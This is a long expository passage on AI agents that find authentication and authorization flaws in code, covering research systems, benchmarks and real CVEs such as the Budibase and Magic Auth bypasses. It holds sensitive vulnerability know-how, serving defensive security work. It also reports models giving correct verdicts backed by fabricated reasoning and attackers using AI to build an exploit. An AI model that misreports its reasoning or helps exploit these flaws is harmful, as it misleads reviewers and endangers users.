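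On 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines, RepoAudit reported 40 real bugs and 11 false ones, a precision of 78.43%. It took 0.44 hours and cost $2.54 per project on average. Without the validator, false reports rose from 11 to 38. Without the instructions to reduce each function to its relevant statements, the agent found only 21 real bugs and made 31 false reports. Much of RepoAudit's performance therefore came from the validator and these instructions, at least with a model from 2024.

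RepoAudit looks for null pointers, memory leaks and memory that is used after it has been freed. These bugs are defined the same way in every program, and a simple pattern search can find where each one starts. A missing membership check has no such starting point. RepoAudit also follows a value through at most four functions, so it can miss a bug that depends on a longer chain.

*DREA* uses a strong model, the planner, to test its own hypothesis about one function. The planner queries a cheaper model, the explorer, for specific facts, such as what calls the function or where the permission rules are. The explorer doesn't decide whether anything is a flaw. After about ten rounds, the planner gives a verdict. To call the function vulnerable, it must describe a plausible path from the attacker's input to the harm.

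The researchers tested DREA on RepoPairBench, a benchmark they built from 100 Python functions with publicly known flaws. Each function comes in a vulnerable and a fixed version, together with the repository as it was at the time. A system gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, so flipping a coin for each version would score 25%. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 scored between 19% and 26% when given only the function, and between 30% and 42% when used as DREA's planner.

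The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that access to the repository was not enough by itself.

| What the model worked with | Both versions right | Fixed versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The function only | 19% | 32% |
| The whole file | 26% | 41% |
| The repository, as a single agent | 24% | 64% |
| The repository, as planner with a separate explorer | 42% | 45% |

The single agent had the same search tools as the explorer but accumulated about 442,000 tokens of mostly raw code, five times as many as DREA's planner. It flagged the fixed versions almost as often as the vulnerable ones (64% against 73%). DREA's explorer was a different model, so the comparison isn't exact. More exploration didn't help DREA either. It used 37% more tokens on average when it missed a flaw than when it found one, probably because the hard cases kept it searching.

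DREA did worst on improper access control, the type of flaw most relevant here, scoring between 0% and 20% depending on the model. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 70% on two kinds of injection. Some flaw types had few examples, so the exact percentages mean little, and the models are at least a generation old. Still, the gap would make sense if following a value through the code is easier than noticing a missing check.

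Changing the prompt is an easier way to impose structure. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes a method called semi-formal reasoning, in which the agent must fill in a template with its premises, the path it traced for each case, the evidence for each claim and a conclusion that follows from them. For a question about code, the agent must also list every function it examined, with the file and line, and what it verified about each. For the document service, the template would have a row for each route, and the space for the membership check would be blank in the export route's row.

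Ugare and Chandra mostly tested the method on pairs of patches. The agent had to predict, without running the code, whether the two patches would pass and fail the same tests. In one pair, both patches were meant to print a year as two digits, and the agent concluded that they were equivalent when it used ordinary reasoning. One patch called `format()`, which is normally a standard Python function. When the agent used semi-formal reasoning, it searched for the definition and found that the file defined its own `format()`, which expected a date and would fail when given a number.

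Across 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8% but took about 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the gain was on equivalent patches, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On patches that behaved differently, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%. Missing a real difference is closer to missing a flaw, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide for security review. On 200 other pairs chosen at random, accuracy was 93.0% with the template and 87.0% for an agent without it.

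The method also raised Opus 4.5's score on a benchmark of questions about code from 78.3% to 87.0%, but the benchmark has only 15 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely improved. Ugare and Chandra left testing the method on security flaws to future work.

### Where a trace breaks

A trace is only as good as the agent's knowledge of what runs next, and source code doesn't always make that clear.

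One reason is dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses which function to call while it is running. If the document service kept some files on its own disk and others with a cloud provider, `read_file` might be two functions with the same name, only one of which checks permissions. An agent that searches for the name and opens the first result may trace the wrong one. The two versions of `format()` caused a similar error, but there the choice was fixed in the source, so a search was enough to find the right one.

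Framework defaults can also determine what a permission check enforces. One example is CVE-2021-43781, a since-fixed flaw in invenio-drafts-resources, a Python package that manages draft records. The function that published a draft called a permission check first but didn't pass it the draft in question. The check therefore tested only for a general permission to publish, which the default policy gave to any user. A model that saw only this function would take the call as proof of protection. *DREA* describes how its agent gathered the missing facts from other files, including the default policy and several neighbouring functions that did pass the draft to the check. The fix loads the draft first and passes it to the check, so that the user's permission is tested for that specific draft.

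In the document service, the equivalent mistake would be a call to `check_permission(user, "download")` with no document. An agent has to read the function's definition to learn what happens when no document is passed.

Configuration is hard to trace because the deciding value may be far from the code that uses it, or not in the repository at all. In one Java bug that Ugare and Chandra used, the failing test called a parser, but the model consistently overlooked the mistake, which was in a class that configured the parser. The document service might have a setting that turns off old export links, with the value stored only on the production server. The agent cannot tell from the source whether the flaw is live, so it should report that the path is open unless the setting has turned the links off. FLINT does roughly this. It can clear an access, report a definite finding, or report a lead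 that depends on a claim it could not verify.

Large applications often consist of separate services that call one another over a network. If another team's service determines who belongs to a workspace, the trace through the document service ends at a request to that service, whose code may be in a repository the agent cannot open. Ugare and Chandra observed a similar situation, in which models without access to an outside library's source guessed what a function did from its name. A function called `verify_member` might check current membership, or it might only check that the account exists.

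An agent can also stop tracing too soon, even in code it can read. Ugare and Chandra describe a case where the semi-formal agent carefully traced five functions and found an input they did not handle. It missed that downstream code already handled the input, and it confidently gave a wrong answer. A careful but incomplete trace can be more persuasive than a vague one without being more correct.

### Right verdicts from wrong paths

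An agent can also reach the correct verdict based on an execution path that does not exist. In the document service, it might flag `export` because it wrongly concludes that outsiders could guess the link codes. The function is vulnerable, so a benchmark that scores only verdicts would count this as a success. But a team that trusted the explanation would make the codes longer, which would not stop former members from downloading documents.

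*DREA* uses the term "lucky hit" for a vulnerable function that a model flags correctly but explains wrongly. It used GPT-4.1 to compare the explanation for each correctly flagged function with the public description of the flaw and its fix. Between 26% and 55% of the explanations were wrong, depending on the model and on whether it could see the repository. Two human experts checked a sample of 50 and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 94% and 96% of them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner, the system flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 of those 80 correctly. The wrong explanations often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was.

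*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in newer models. Two security experts read the explanations that four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, gave for 64 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C functions. Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their breakdown shows a less serious problem for most of the models. Between 19% and 34% of answers relied on unverifiable claims about code the model had not seen or about a project's conventions. Only Sonnet 5 regularly cited outside facts, such as earlier known flaws, and 61% of those citations were wrong. The verdicts were right only 46% to 60% of the time, so some of the correct ones were probably luck.

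One of their examples involves a C function that removes an entry from an index, though an outdated comment describes it as removing the entry itself. A few lines later, the program releases the entry's memory and then uses it again, which is a real flaw. The model correctly reported a use of memory after its release, but it relied on the comment and named the wrong line as the release and an earlier, harmless line as the misuse. A second model, asked to judge the explanation, also relied on the comment.

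To catch such errors, Hu and colleagues built a system called VERA. The model must record its reasoning in a fixed form that lists the relevant variables, execution paths, state changes and verdict. VERA then checks this record for eight kinds of error, including assuming what an unseen function does, omitting a step, inventing a path, relying on code that can never run, and reaching a verdict that contradicts the earlier steps. Ordinary programs do most of the checks by comparing the record with the source code, and a language model does the rest.

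VERA's results for six models show little connection between sound reasoning and a correct verdict. The reasoning contradicted the verdict in 64% of records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect ones. The two groups differed even less on the other checks. Some of these errors may be mistakes in filling in the form, so the rates could overstate how often the underlying reasoning failed. Even so, the results give a reviewer no reason to trust an explanation just because the verdict was right.

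The models also seemed to judge code by how it looked. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models examined, every model wrongly flagged the same 103 safe ones, while there were only 37 flawed ones that all six missed. In about a third of 777 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, a model's reasoning failed exactly the same checks on both versions. If the model had followed the execution paths, the fix should usually have changed the result.

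The models did worse when relevant code was outside their view. To establish that a program never releases a resource, such as an open file, a model has to follow every path to its end, and some of those paths left the code that Hu and colleagues supplied. The models flagged 75% of the real cases and 73% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Some made up for the missing code by citing release operations that were not in the source. A missing permission check is hard to establish for much the same reason, since the agent must show that no code on the path performs the check, including code it has not opened.

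Several systems now test the steps of an explanation separately from its conclusion. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates an agent's claims into formal statements and compares them with statements derived from the code. VERA's conventional checks caught every contradictory verdict that Hu and colleagues planted in their test records. VERA uses a language model to recognise unsupported assumptions, and this was much less reliable. Two of the three models they tried caught between 20% and 55% of the planted assumptions, depending on the type of flaw. The third caught at least 90%, with some false alarms. If an agent's conclusion about the document service depends on the claim that another team's membership service rejects former members, someone still has to read the membership service's code or test it.

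## Finding gaps in authentication and authorization logic

When an agent traces the routes of the document-sharing service, it checks each path against the rule that only current members of a workspace may download its documents. The service's description included that rule, but in a real codebase the agent usually has to infer it, and even a careful trace gives the wrong answer if the rule is wrong. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* found that when models wrote fixes, they most often got the content of the new check wrong. It suggests that the hardest part of a repair is reconstructing the intended policy, and notes that source code is often the only material available for this.

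### Working out a rule nobody wrote down

*ABSENTIA* gives the example of a route that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who requests it by number. As with the bulletin board's private messages, this is a flaw only because the application's rules restrict each invoice to the account that owns it.

Before the system judges any route, an agent reads the surrounding code to work out the application's rule for who may see which records. Some applications base it on who owns a record, some on ranked roles, and some on both. If every stored invoice names an owning account, for example, ownership is probably part of the rule.

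Suppose the document-sharing service also lets administrators invite people to a workspace by email. An agent might find these clues about who may accept an invitation:

| Clue | What the agent finds | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The function that creates an invitation takes an `address` | The name may describe how the code used to work |
| Data model | Each stored invitation includes that address | The service may need it only to send the email |
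| Tests | A test confirms that an expired invitation fails | Developers test only the cases they thought of |
| Documentation | The help page says "invite a colleague by email" | It doesn't say whether the colleague may pass the invitation on |
| Sibling routes | The route for accepting ownership of a document compares addresses | Ownership may deserve a stricter rule |
| Purpose | Invitations let administrators choose who joins | Some services deliberately offer links that anyone can use |

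None of these clues is conclusive, but together they suggest that an invitation is for one person. An agent should report the rule as an inference and cite its evidence, so a developer who knows the product can correct it.

Knowing what code is meant to do is sometimes the best clue to a flaw in it. Carlini and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview understands that a login function should admit only authorized users, even when the code contains a way to bypass that restriction. They say the model can "reliably" distinguish what code should do from what it does, but they give no measurements.

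GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a system that records the purpose of the code before looking for flaws. A model divides the repository into components, reads their code and documentation, and notes what each is for, where outside input enters and what an ordinary user can do. Later prompts include instructions to judge suspected flaws against these notes, which can also show that suspicious code is harmless. For example, if a command-line tool exists to run whatever script its user supplies, the user gains nothing by injecting a command into it. In another case, the model found that people who could only read a document could make an editable copy of it, but judged this harmless because they could already copy and paste the text.

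Comparing routes that do similar things can provide more specific evidence. GitHub found a flaw in Outline, an application for shared documents, where adding a user to a document required permission to manage users, but adding a group required only permission to edit. An editor could therefore gain administrator rights over a document by giving them to a group they belonged to. The model's notes included the difference between the two permissions. Outline fixed the flaw within three days.

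In *Suspected Until Inspected*, FLINT automates this comparison. It records which checks protect each type of object throughout an application. If at least two sibling routes enforce a stronger check than the route under review, FLINT asks the model which access that check should have protected. The comparison can add a finding but never clear one, which is sensible because the siblings may all share the same mistake.

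Once the agent has a candidate rule, it can try to find a violation, a step *ABSENTIA* calls invariant falsification. For each route, the agent lists the properties the route should guarantee and finds the code that should enforce each one. It then tries to describe a request that the application would accept even though the rule forbids it. If the agent succeeds, it must report the rule, the relevant lines, the conditions for the request to work and the effect that would demonstrate the violation. These requirements make it harder for the agent to submit a vague suspicion.

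Writing the rules down cut the number of reports by a third, and the system still found the same known flaws. Of the 11 flaws it missed, 8 were on routes it had found but misjudged, and 3 were on routes absent from its map.

The rule also has to be specific enough to test. Yang and colleagues used a since-fixed flaw in Gitea, a code-hosting platform, that let collaborators with read-only access obtain an unpublished release. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the rule from the running application. GPT-5.4 had the same access to the application and reported four genuine defects, but never recognised that the release was unpublished or that the collaborator shouldn't have it. A rule such as "check permissions on releases" would have been too vague to help because it doesn't specify which users may see a release at which stage.

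### Six things that must match

Many access rules require several facts to match. A password-reset code, for example, should work only for the account it was issued for. A check that ties a credential to the user, organization, action or time it was issued for is called a binding. WorkOS built its prompt for finding logic flaws around a chain of such bindings:

credential ↔ organization ↔ session ↔ object ↔ action ↔ time

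| Part of the chain | What the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Credential | Did the service issue this code, key or token? |
| Organization | Is it valid for the customer whose data the request concerns? |
| Session | Does it belong to the person presenting it? |
| Object | Does it cover this particular document or account? |
| Action | Did the service issue it for this operation? |
| Time | Is it still valid, and does it belong to this stage of the process? |

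For each link, the agent determines whether the code checks it, whether every path includes the check, and whether the values come from the same source of truth. Comparing the sources catches facts that are individually genuine but don't belong together. Suppose the document service looks up a user's membership in its database but takes the user's role from a token issued last week. A member who lost administrator rights yesterday would still pass as an administrator.

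WorkOS developed the prompt after a security engineer found a serious flaw while reviewing code with a model's help. Models missed the flaw when the engineers simply asked them to find security problems in the same code. The engineers then used the flaw as a test and added the reasoning steps the models had skipped to the prompt, until frontier models found it fairly reliably. The prompt tells the model to map each flow, decide what would count as serious harm, propose a few specific attacks, check them against the code, and state what an attacker would gain.

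The prompt also tells the model to assume that the code contains at least one critical flaw and to prove to itself that each risky flow is safe. WorkOS found that models did better when told that a flaw was present than when asked to look for one, but it gives no success rates. The engineers tried to keep the prompt general, but they refined it on one flaw, so it may work best on similar ones. Telling a model that a flaw exists could also encourage false reports, which WorkOS says were "not unusual".

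The chain covers login and invitations, which some other systems leave out. *ABSENTIA* excludes forged sessions and abuse of login or password reset. *Suspected Until Inspected* assumes the application has identified the caller correctly, and excludes links designed to grant access to whoever holds them. Their results are therefore evidence about authorization, and provide little evidence of how well agents examine the login process.

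### An invitation that works for the wrong person

This pseudocode shows how the document service handles invitations. Both functions run after `require_session`, so the service knows who is logged in.

```
create_invitation(request, workspace_id, address):
    workspace = load_workspace(workspace_id)
    if request.user is not in workspace.admins: stop
    invitation = save_invitation(workspace, address, expires in 7 days)
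    send_email(address, invitation.code)

accept_invitation(request, code):
    invitation = find_invitation(code)
    if invitation is missing or expired: stop
    add request.user to invitation.workspace.members
```

An agent can go through the chain for `accept_invitation`:

| Part of the chain | What the code does | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Finds a stored invitation with this code | No |
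| Organization | Takes the workspace from the stored invitation | No |
| Session | Accepts whoever is logged in, whatever their address | Yes |
| Object | Changes the member list of that same workspace | No |
| Action | Adds an ordinary member, as the administrator intended | No |
| Time | Rejects an expired code but accepts the same code repeatedly | Yes |

An invitation meant for one new employee could therefore admit anyone who has an account and obtains the code, perhaps from a forwarded email. Several people could also use the same invitation before it expires.

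The developer may have assumed that emailing the code was enough because only the invited person would see it. Packetlabs' *Tenant Invitations and the Hidden Risk of Cross-Tenant Identity Confusion* explains how this can fail. Many applications treat opening an invitation link as proof that the person controls the invited address, but some also give the link to the administrator who created it. An administrator who can open the link and finish setting up the account may be able to create an identity under someone else's email address without access to the mailbox.

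The corrected function compares the addresses and lets each invitation work only once:

```
accept_invitation(request, code):
    invitation = find_invitation(code)
    if invitation is missing, expired or used: stop
    if request.user.verified_address is not invitation.address: stop
    mark invitation as used
    add request.user to invitation.workspace.members
```

The comparison works only if the service has verified the user's address. Otherwise, an intruder could enter the invited address in their own profile. Two people sharing a login could also submit the code at almost the same moment, and both requests might pass the check for a used invitation before either marks it as used. The service should therefore check and mark the invitation in a single database operation.

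The agent should then search for other code that adds members to a workspace. If people without accounts accept invitations through a separate sign-up page, that page needs the same checks.

### A login code that worked in another organization

WorkOS found and fixed a missing check in Magic Auth, its feature for logging in with a one-time code instead of a password. The service stored each code with the user's email address in a record called a challenge. At login, it found the challenge by its ID and compared the code. If the code was correct, it treated the email address as verified and signed in the user with that address. It did not check whether the challenge and the login came from the same environment, which is a separately administered set of users.

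The owner of an environment could also obtain login codes for its users through an API. If the owner created a user with someone else's email address, the login system would accept that user's code for the real person's account in another environment. Giving owners these codes had seemed harmless because they already controlled the users in their own environments. Challenge IDs from the API and the login page referred to the same stored records, although their different formats made the challenges appear separate.

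An attacker with only a free account and the victim's email address could have logged in as any user of any organization that had enabled the feature. WorkOS found no evidence that anyone had done so.

Several of the bindings were sound, since the login code was genuine and the service enforced its expiry and limited attempts. Looking up a challenge by its ID alone would also have been safe if outsiders could never obtain a valid login code and ID from another environment. They could, but to see this a reviewer had to connect the parts of the source code that issued challenges, formatted their IDs and handled login. WorkOS says the flaw would also have been hard to find by testing the running service, because nothing visible suggested that the two ID formats were related.

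*ABSENTIA* has a separate stage for flaws that involve more than one route. Its agents note behaviour that breaks no rule by itself but could matter in combination with another route, such as letting a user choose the name of an uploaded file. That could be dangerous if another route serves the stored files to everyone without checking what they are. The system pairs notes and findings that involve the same source file, and an agent then reads both routes. Pairing by file might miss a flaw like the one in Magic Auth, where the relevant code was in different parts of the codebase.

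### Checking the wrong person or object

A permission check can run on every path and still test the wrong condition. Graylog's check, for example, covered the caller but not the account that would own the new token. Most people create tokens for themselves, so the caller and the owner are usually the same person. A test that covered only this case would pass.

In its security notice, Graylog (2025) advises customers to search their audit logs for tokens whose creator and owner differ, but warns that some users may legitimately create tokens for others. Requiring the creator and owner to match would therefore be close to the missing rule, but too strict. The code has to check whether the caller is allowed to create a token for that owner. Customers who couldn't immediately install the fixed version, 6.2.4, could restrict token creation to administrators.

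Developers can also mistakenly check only a general permission when they need to check access to a specific object. n8n, a workflow automation tool, had a function that stopped a running workflow given its ID, without checking whether the caller had access to that workflow. The flaw is now public and fixed. Yang and colleagues report that Kimi K2.6 detected that the check was missing from the source code but never tested whether one user could stop another's workflow.

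A check can mention an object without examining it. Suppose the document service used this code before deleting a document:

```
description = {id: doc_id, owner: request.user}
if not may_delete(request.user, description): stop
delete_document(doc_id)
```

The description always names the caller as the owner, whoever owns the document, so if owners may delete their documents, every caller passes. A model could easily approve this code because it appears to check the right user, action and object. *Suspected Until Inspected* has FLINT reject checks like this, where the description contains the caller's details but nothing from the stored object. The service should load the document first and give `may_delete` the owner recorded in it.

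The agent needs to confirm that the permission check covers every object a request can select, including the place where a new object will go. Code that handles a request to delete five documents might check permission only for the first. Code that creates a document might let the client name any workspace as its owner, so an outsider could add files to that workspace.

Some objects have no owner to compare with the caller. A guest's order, for example, belongs to no account, so a shop needs another way to decide who may see it. GitHub found that signed-in customers of WooCommerce shops could view guests' orders, including their names, addresses and phone numbers. WooCommerce has since fixed this. GitHub's researchers then examined more shop applications and found similar flaws in three of them. A flaw in one application can therefore suggest where to look in others, although the agent still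 has to work out each application's access rule.

### Checks that happen too early, out of order or on only one route

The document service's old export links keep working after their creator loses access. Long-lived connections can have the same problem. If the service checked membership only when someone opened a document for live editing, a user removed by an administrator could keep editing until the connection closed. *Everyone is finding vulns. The hard part is proving them* (Cao and Chaddha) describes a real tool that checked a login token when a connection opened but not for later messages.

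Repeating every check at the time of use is sometimes wrong. A company might deliberately keep an export link working after its creator's membership ends, for example so that an outside auditor can still use it. The agent should determine which facts can change between creation and use, and whether the rule depends on their current values.

A user may also be able to skip a login step. Suppose the document service adds two-factor authentication, which requires a one-time code as well as a password. The login page creates a session after accepting the password and marks it as complete after accepting the code. But `require_session` was written before this change and checks only that a session exists and has not expired. Someone with a stolen password could skip the code and go straight to the documents.

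The new feature created a partly logged-in state that the old function did not account for, though neither login step is necessarily wrong when read alone. An agent can find this kind of flaw by listing the possible session states and working out which ones each route should accept. Here, `/documents/{doc_id}` should require a complete session, while the page that accepts the code must also allow an incomplete one.

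A program may also implement the same process more than once. Rocket.Chat, a chat application, had a separate login service for deployments that split the application into smaller services. GitHub reports that this service started comparing the supplied password with the stored one but did not wait for the result. JavaScript treats a pending result as true, so the service accepted any password for any user who had a password set.

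An agent can find a flaw like this by working backwards, as it did from `read_file`. Searching for every function that creates a session or issues a login token would reveal other ways to log in, including through old versions of the API and services for mobile apps. The agent can then compare the checks on each route. If an old route lacks a check that all the newer ones have, it deserves particular attention, though its developers may have had a reason for the difference.

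### Exemptions that cover too much

Most applications exempt some requests from requiring a login, including requests for the login page itself. The code may have a flaw if it exempts any request that the developers didn't mean to exempt. The agent therefore has to consider every request that could satisfy an exemption, including those the developers never had in mind.

Budibase, a platform for building internal business tools, exempted webhooks from its authentication and authorization checks. A webhook is an address that another service sends automatic messages to, usually without logging in as a user. The code looked for a webhook's path anywhere in the requested web address, including the query string, where the client can add its own values. A request for a protected page could therefore count as a webhook request. NVD's *CVE-2026-31816 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw,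 says that such requests skipped all authentication, authorization and role checks, so anyone on the internet could reach any endpoint on the server. The flaw affected version 3.31.4 and earlier, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24118* advises upgrading to a later release that fixes it.

An agent called Neo found the flaw. Cao and Chaddha, whose company makes Neo, say it first mapped the code that controlled access to Budibase. It then read the webhook exemption and checked what Koa, Budibase's web framework, included in the value that the code searched. Webhooks did need an exemption, and the code looked reasonable to anyone who assumed the value contained only the path. Neo confirmed the flaw by testing a running copy of Budibase.

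Budibase had made the same mistake elsewhere. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41428* describes a flaw, fixed in version 3.35.4, in how Budibase recognised its public endpoints. The code searched the whole address, including the query string. According to OSV's *GHSA-8783-3wgf-jggf*, the flaw exposed endpoints that relied only on the general login check. Endpoints reserved for administrators and app builders were safe because they had a second, independent check. The advisory recommends comparing only the path and requiring a full match.

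GitHub found that models sometimes overlooked one of several layers of authentication and reported flaws that the overlooked layer prevented. An agent should account for all the layers before it reports a flaw.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-48151* (June 2026) describes another problem with the Budibase webhook exemption. The exemption covered an endpoint meant only for application builders, so anyone who knew of a particular webhook could, without logging in, change the data format it expected. Stricter path matching would not have helped, because the exemption itself included the wrong endpoint. Budibase fixed this in version 3.39.0. When a review finds an overly broad exemption, it therefore makes sense to look for the same mistake elsewhere and to check each exempt endpoint separately.

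A permission check can also contain exemptions. Suppose the document service allowed a download if the user was a member *or* if the request was marked as an internal preview. If the client could add that mark, anyone could avoid the membership check. *Suspected Until Inspected* describes how FLINT does not count a check as protection when the client controls an alternative to it. FLINT treats an exception reserved for administrators differently, because ordinary users cannot make themselves administrators.

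### Login bypasses found with models

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a flaw that criminals planned to use in a mass attack. The flaw let anyone with a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. It came from an exception that the developer had written into the code based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. Google did not name the tool or give details of the exception. It worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

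This was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group had identified attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The group had high confidence that a model helped them find the flaw and write the attack program, though it did not think the model was Google's Gemini. Its published evidence includes the program's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that it discovered the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

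Google's explanation of how a model could have found the flaw is plausible. In this kind of flaw, the code contains both the rule that enforces two-factor authentication and an exception that contradicts it. A model can compare the two, which Google's report calls "effectively reading the developer's intent". The report says frontier models still struggled with complex authorization in large organizations, where the rules may depend on many roles and systems.

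The same report says attackers have tried to make models better at finding logic flaws. Some experimented with a plugin containing more than 85,000 past cases from WooYun, a Chinese bug-bounty platform. The cases could help a model find flaws it might otherwise miss. WorkOS did something similar when it used its engineers' reasoning to improve its prompt.

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a large number of logic flaws in web applications, including multiple complete authentication bypasses that let unauthenticated users make themselves administrators. Other flaws let attackers log in to an account without its password or two-factor code. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details because the developers had not yet fixed any of the web application logic flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

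For some other unpatched flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short value calculated from a document, which outsiders can use later to confirm that nobody has changed the document. They published no hashes for the web login bypasses, so outsiders cannot judge from their account how hard these flaws were to find or how many similar reports were wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot validate logic flaws as dependably as memory errors.

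## Choosing a search method

Most of the agents described so far read code and compare it with a rule they have inferred. A model can also try to prove that the code obeys the rule, or set up a conventional tool, such as a fuzzer, to look for a violation. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four such methods and found that the simplest ones worked best.

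### Four ways to look for a broken rule

Suppose the document service has a rule that every member of a workspace either created it or was invited by an administrator. Each method would test this rule differently.

In agentic code review, the model reads the code, proposes a way someone might break the rule, and looks for evidence. For example, it might check whether a forwarded invitation works for the wrong person by opening the original version of `accept_invitation`, and find that the function adds whoever is logged in.

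In an informal correctness proof, the model argues in ordinary language that the code always obeys the rule. One way to do this is by induction. Let I(s) mean that the rule holds when the service is in state s. The model has to establish two things:

- I(s₀) holds, where s₀ is the state just after someone creates the workspace
- for every operation f that can change the member list, if I(s) holds, then I(f(s)) holds

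If the rule holds at the start and every operation preserves it, no sequence of operations can break it. A new workspace contains only its creator, so the rule holds at the start, and removing a member can't break it. But `accept_invitation` adds whoever is logged in, and no line establishes that the administrator invited that person. The proof fails at this step, which reveals the flaw. This method's weakness is that no program checks the argument, so the model may accept a step that doesn't follow.

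In model-assisted fuzzing, the model writes code that feeds inputs to the program, along with an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. A fuzzer then does the searching. Here the assertion would compare the member list with the list of people invited, giving the fuzzer the oracle that logic flaws normally lack. Models can already do much of the preparation. PentesterLab (2026) describes how GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote test code for around a dozen entry points in the compression library zlib. It also worked out that one crash depended on a state that real programs were unlikely to create.

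In model-driven symbolic execution, the model chooses the code to check and writes the rule as a condition, and an engine searches for an input that violates it. The engine can give a definite answer, but the number of paths through the code can grow too large to search, a problem known as path explosion. The engine also needs a simplified version of everything the code depends on, such as the database of invitations.

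### Twenty-one known bugs

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers chose 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026 for the comparison. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, which handles PNG images, and four in compression libraries (three in zstd and one in Brotli).

Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched source code but not the patch, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After each run, a grader ran the inputs on the patched and unpatched versions and counted the bug as rediscovered if the two versions gave different outputs or return values for any input. Each method had three runs per bug, and one success was enough.

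In the blind trials, the model had only the source code and had to infer the rule that the bug broke. In the informed trials, the researchers also supplied the rule.

| Method | Bugs found with source code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Model-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Model-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

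The score for symbolic execution understates how many bugs the model found. When the model had the rule, it found 13 of the bugs while reading the source code. The symbolic execution engine, a conventional tool meant to make the search more reliable, confirmed only two of them and discarded the rest.

With only 21 bugs, 17 of them from two projects, the differences between review and proofs are too small to rank the two. The gap between those methods and the others is much harder to attribute to chance. The scores measure recall on known bugs but not precision, because the model isn't penalized for wrong inputs.

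The researchers also assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule. This is safer than trusting a verdict alone, because the model had to produce an input that worked. Luck probably played little part, since fuzzing, which relies on trying many inputs, found nothing in the blind trials.

### How much the missing rule matters

Supplying the rule raised the code review score from 11 to 20 and the proof score from 8 to 21. Mythos 5 could therefore find nearly every violation when it was given the rule. Proofs may have gained more because a proof has to start from a precise statement. If the model writes a statement that is too weak, the proof can succeed while the bug remains.

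The gap probably overstates how much of the difficulty lies in inferring rules. SQLite has many rules, and the researchers supplied the one the bug broke, which also hinted at where to look. A developer who gives an agent a complete access policy helps it less, because the agent still has to find which rule the code breaks and where.

Knowing which rules a system must obey was a problem long before language models. In 2001, *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, by Engler, Chen and colleagues, called it a major difficulty in finding errors, since developers often left the rules undocumented. Their tools inferred what programmers seemed to believe and looked for contradictions. For example, code that uses a pointer implies that the pointer is valid, so a later check for null suggests a mistake. FLINT's comparison of sibling routes descends from this idea.

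Anthropic's benchmark also contains only libraries, whose rules may be easier to infer than those of a login system. PNG and Brotli have published standards, which a model may know from training, and data should be unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. No standard specifies whether a colleague may use a forwarded invitation. Access flaws are also harder to trigger with a single input. In the document service, the old export links are exposed only after a workspace member creates a link and then leaves. The blind scores are therefore weak evidence about login systems, and benchmarks built from whole applications are a better guide.

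Fuzzing may also be more useful than its single success suggests. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, in which a model writes invariants into the code as assertions and a fuzzer tries to break them. An ordinary fuzzer favours inputs that reach new code. CODE-AUGUR's fuzzer also favours inputs that come closer to violating an assertion, so it can make gradual progress instead of having to find a violation by chance. On two benchmarks, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than other leading agents, including the winner of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition. The benchmarks differ from Anthropic's, so the results don't conflict directly, but they suggest that how well fuzzing works depends heavily on how the fuzzer uses the rule.

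### Agents that write property-based tests

An ordinary test checks one example, such as whether a particular former member can open a particular document. A property-based test states something that should hold for every valid input, and a testing framework generates inputs to try to find a counterexample. For the document service, an agent could write:

```
for any sequence of joins, departures, new export links and downloads:
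    run the sequence on a test copy of the service
    whenever a download succeeds:
        check that the person downloading is a current member
```

The framework might eventually generate a sequence in which a member creates an export link, leaves, and then uses the link. The person writing the test only has to think of the rule, not of that particular case.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that tests Python code. The agent reads the code and its documentation, proposes properties the code should satisfy, and writes and runs tests for them. It then considers whether each failure is due to the code or the test, and whether each passing test was worth running. In one case, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed this, removed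 the wrapper and found a bug.

Some of the properties were simple. For example, samples from one statistical distribution must be positive, but the agent found that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative ones. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, the agent tested whether splitting a dictionary into pieces and rejoining them gave back the original. It didn't, because the code kept returning the first piece.

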